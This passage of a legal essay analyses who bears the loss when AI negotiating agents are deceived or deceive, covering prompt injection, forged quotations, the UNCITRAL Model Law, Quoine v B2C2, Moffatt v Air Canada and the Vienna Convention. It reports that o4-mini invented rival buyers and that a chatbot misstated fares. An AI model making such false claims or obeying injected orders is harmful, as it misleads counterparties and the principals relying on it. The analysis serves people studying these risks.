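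A program isn't a person in law, so it can't hold authority in this sense. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, treats it as a tool in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes whatever an automated system does to the person who uses it, even if the result is surprising. Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. By these rules, the seller itself offered the machine at 40, and its private instruction to stay above 60 doesn't count against an honest buyer.

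The Model Law is a template that the UN General Assembly recommended to governments in December 2024, and it binds nobody until a state enacts it. It also leaves the older rules in place. For example, if a broker runs the program for the seller, the ordinary law of agency still determines whether the broker's deals bind the seller.

UNCITRAL offers states an optional exception in Article 8. The buyer can't rely on a sale that the seller could not reasonably have expected if the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller didn't expect it. An honest buyer who receives a mistaken offer of 40 for a machine that usually sells for 80 can probably keep the bargain, because firms hold clearance sales, but a buyer offered the same machine for 0.40 should have realised that something was wrong.

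A buyer who used prompt injection knew that the seller did not expect the resulting sale. The buyer's best argument is that the attack is so well known that a seller with an unprotected agent could have expected such a sale. But it would be odd to protect attackers because their method is well known, and Article 8 doesn't displace the ordinary law of fraud anyway. The parties can agree to give up the Article 8 exception, however, so a marketplace whose terms make every deal final could remove it.

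### Mistakes made by programs

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied the existing law of mistake to trades between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the market-making orders on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but didn't update its pricing program to match, so the program lost access to prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading firm, had designed its program to keep working when the exchange had too few orders by using a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

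B2C2's program then sold ether to two customers trading with borrowed funds, at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the 13 trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. A majority of the court decided that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had no right to cancel them.

*Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, explains that a unilateral mistake requires one side to be wrong about a fundamental term of the contract and the other side to be aware of it. The court therefore had to decide whose awareness counted, and it chose the programmer's. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the program's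 offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of such a mistake. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trade could count.

The customers' mistake was also of the wrong kind because, as Asia Law Network explains, it was about how the exchange worked and not about a term of the contract. The same distinction would hurt the machine seller. An agent that believes a fake recall or obeys a planted order still has the price right. It is wrong about the recall or about who gave the order, and neither is a term of the sale.

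The test also fits language models poorly. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its programmer could say in advance what it would do. The fake official notices in *Profit is the Red Team* came from an automated search rather than a programmer. A firm that reads its agent's messages and lets such notices continue would have the knowledge the court looked for, but one that never reads them could plead ignorance. The test would then reward the firm for not looking, unless courts decide that it should have looked.

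### False statements

The law of misrepresentation fits the fake recall better, because it covers false beliefs about facts outside the contract. In general, a party can undo a contract if the other side's false statement of fact led it to agree, and it can also claim damages if the other side lied deliberately. Such statements include "The manufacturer has recalled this model" and "another dealer has offered me one for 65". A court is much less likely to undo a sale over a buyer's false claim that it couldn't go above 70, since negotiators expect each other to bluff about their limits.

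Prompt injection is harder to classify, because a court could treat the planted text as a false statement about who was instructing the agent or as something closer to forging the seller's signature. Either way, the seller has a stronger case than it would under the law of mistake.

The seller still has to show that the statement caused the sale, which raises the question of whether a program can be deceived in the legal sense. While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule that would determine a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party deployed it, but left the matter to judges. A seller could argue that it set up its agent to respond to news about the machine, and that the buyer gave the agent false news.

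Causation might be easier to prove when the negotiator is a program, because the seller can replay the negotiation many times with and without the false claim, which nobody can do with a human salesman. If the agent usually gets about 80 without the recall story and 40 with it, that is strong evidence that the story lowered the price, provided the seller kept the log and can still run the same version of the model.

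A buyer's agent may also invent a claim that its principal never asked for or knew about. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that the principal's ignorance may not be a defence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was looking for flights when a chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline didn't allow this.

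The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, roughly the difference between the two fares, according to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability* quotes the tribunal as saying that the airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

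Carelessness may therefore be enough to make a principal liable for its agent's false claims, such as o4-mini's claims about rival buyers who did not exist. But Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own fares, and two firms negotiating the sale of a machine may not owe each other the same care. A small-claims decision also carries little weight in other courts.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) takes a similar position on businesses that deal with consumers. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells a business that it is responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These rules protect consumers, so a supplier misled by a large buyer's agent can't rely on them.

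### Who is left with the loss

If a court undoes the sale, the seller gets the machine back and returns the 40. That may be impossible if the buyer has already resold it. In common-law countries, misrepresentation usually leaves a sale valid until the victim cancels it, so an honest second buyer who bought the machine before then can normally keep it. The seller then has to claim money from the liar, who may have disappeared.

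Undoing deals is a weak deterrent by itself. An honest purchase at 80 gains the buyer 20, and a dishonest one at 40 gains it 60. Let c be the chance that the seller discovers the lie and cancels the deal. If the buyer faces no other penalty, lying pays on average when:

60 × (1 − c) > 20

So lying pays unless sellers catch at least two thirds of the liars. If a lie brings the price down to 61, the liar gains 39, and sellers need to catch only about half of the liars to make lying unprofitable. But they are much less likely to notice, because 61 is above the limit and looks like an ordinary bad deal. Damages and fines make lying less attractive, but few people will sue over a loss of 20. Moffatt got his 650 dollars about 15 months after he booked.

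Unless the seller succeeds in a claim against the buyer, the seller bears the loss. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated systems produce. The seller might recover something from the company that supplied the agent, but the Model Law doesn't deal with that claim, which depends on other law and on the supply contract.

### Why a treaty is different

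Suppose a neighbouring state gives a government's negotiating agent forged survey data showing that a border town's reservoir is nearly dry, and the agent agrees to give up the town. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), this agreement would normally bind nobody. Article 7, which describes who may represent a state, mentions only persons. Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. Others generally need "full powers", a document in which the state names them as its representatives, though states can dispense with it. Under Article 8, if someone without authority agrees to a treaty, the agreement has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

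A government is therefore not bound by its program's text until it does something further, unlike a seller, which has to escape a deal that its program has already made. Article 11, however, lets states express consent by any means they agree on, so two governments might arrange for their programs to bind them, though people would have to make that arrangement first.

The government's representative can also exceed a specific restriction on their authority, such as an order to keep the town. Under Article 47, the state is still bound by the treaty, as the seller is by a sale, unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. Article 46 is almost as strict about domestic law. A state can object that its consent broke its own treaty-making rules only if the breach was obvious and the rule was of fundamental importance.

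If the foreign minister signs a binding treaty because of the forged survey, the government can invoke Article 48 on error or Article 49 on fraud. Error covers a false assumption about a fact that was an essential basis of the state's consent. But a state cannot claim error if its own conduct contributed to the mistake or if the circumstances should have alerted it. The other side could argue that the state contributed to the mistake by relying on an easily deceived agent.

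Fraud has no such exception, but the deceiver must be another negotiating state. If an outside power forged the survey to cause trouble, the government could argue only error. It must also act promptly, because under Article 45 it loses both arguments if it learns the truth and then behaves as though the treaty were valid.

A state that shows it was deceived may still not get the town back. It has to notify the other parties of its fraud claim and normally give them at least three months to object. If they object, the dispute goes to negotiation or other peaceful means, and after a year either side can start conciliation. The other state's troops may be in the town throughout, and the deceived state has no automatic right to a court judgment on fraud.

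Ratification is a better protection because it comes before the state is bound. When a treaty requires it, signing does not commit the state to the terms. The government must confirm its consent in a separate act, often after a vote in parliament. In the meantime, Article 18 obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the state can end this duty by making clear that it won't join. Engineers could visit the reservoir before ratification, and if they found it full, the government could refuse to ratify.

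This safeguard disappears if the treaty takes effect on signature, which the Vienna Convention allows and negotiators may prefer in an emergency. The safeguard also depends on someone checking the facts, not just the text. A government that ratifies despite warning signs loses its best chance to refuse and weakens any later claim of error.

### The rules now being written

Companies and regulators are also working on rules for ordinary purchases. The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic is consulting law firms about negotiation standards for its agents. According to Clubic's summary of the report, the company wants to know when an agent should go back to its user and how wary it should be of the other side's agent without becoming paranoid. The Insider's summary adds that the company is also asking how insistent agents should be. Anthropic declined to comment, and the report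 relies on two unnamed sources.

The CMA is more concerned about whom the agent serves. Its report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", for example if its provider's commercial interests influence what it recommends. The report's main example is a service whose agent negotiates offers, switches suppliers and buys things within limits the consumer sets. It suggests safeguards including mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions, detailed logs, and clear liability if the agent acts outside its instructions. It also calls for reliable ways to verify an agent's identity and authority to act.

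The law on this question remains unsettled. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that a forum of four British regulators warned that autonomous systems blur liability, consent and user control. In the United States, the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes Congressman Bill Foster, who worried about legal certainty when an agent causes a payment to go wrong.

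### What a signed mandate could do

Anthropic has reportedly examined the idea of a document, signed by the user, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Clubic compares this to the mandate in French law, under which representatives cannot exceed the powers they were given, but notes that an AI agent is not a person.

A mandate would help most with the sale at 40. If the buyer has seen a mandate that forbids sales below 60, it can't claim that it thought the price was authorised. This protects the seller in the same way that notice under Article 47 protects a state. But the mandate also reveals the seller's limit, so a buyer that can hold to its offer will now offer 60. The seller could publish a minimum of 30 to hide its limit, but the mandate would then permit the sale at 40.

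A sealed mandate avoids part of this problem. The seller could deposit its real limit with the marketplace before the talks and tell buyers only that a sale below the sealed figure isn't final until the seller confirms it. The deposit stops the seller from inventing a higher limit after a deal it regrets. But each refusal to confirm would give the buyer a clue about the limit, and an honest buyer would have to wait to learn whether the sale was final. A price check in code would stop the sale at 40 with less trouble, before there was anything to dispute.

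Now suppose the buyer shows a forged quotation from another dealer and the agent sells at 61. The agent has stayed within its authority, so the seller cannot use the mandate to escape the sale. The mandate could even weaken the seller's position slightly by proving that the seller had authorised sales at that price. The CMA's suggestion of liability for agents that act outside their instructions has the same gap, since it would cover the sale at 40 but not the one at 61.

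A mandate can cover some of these deceptions if it limits what the agent may rely on as well as what it may accept. For example, it could allow sales below 75 only after the other dealer has confirmed the quotation directly. A sale at 61 based on a forged document would then exceed the agent's authority, and a buyer who had read the condition could not rely on the agent's authority to make that sale. Publishing the condition reveals something about the seller's target price, but much less than publishing the limit.

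The seller can also ask the buyer to guarantee in the contract every factual statement its agent made during the talks. A false quotation would then be a breach of contract, and the seller would not have to prove that anyone meant to lie. Standard terms would make such clauses easier to use, and the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, has a project on contracts between businesses. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft that the institute has not yet approved.

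Referring the deal to the user would help if the user checked the quotation. A seller who approves the sale after seeing the same forged quotation still loses money, but can at least say that the lie deceived a person. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* points out that how often an agent pauses for approval is a design choice, and that it matters whether the developer, the business deploying the agent or the user makes it.
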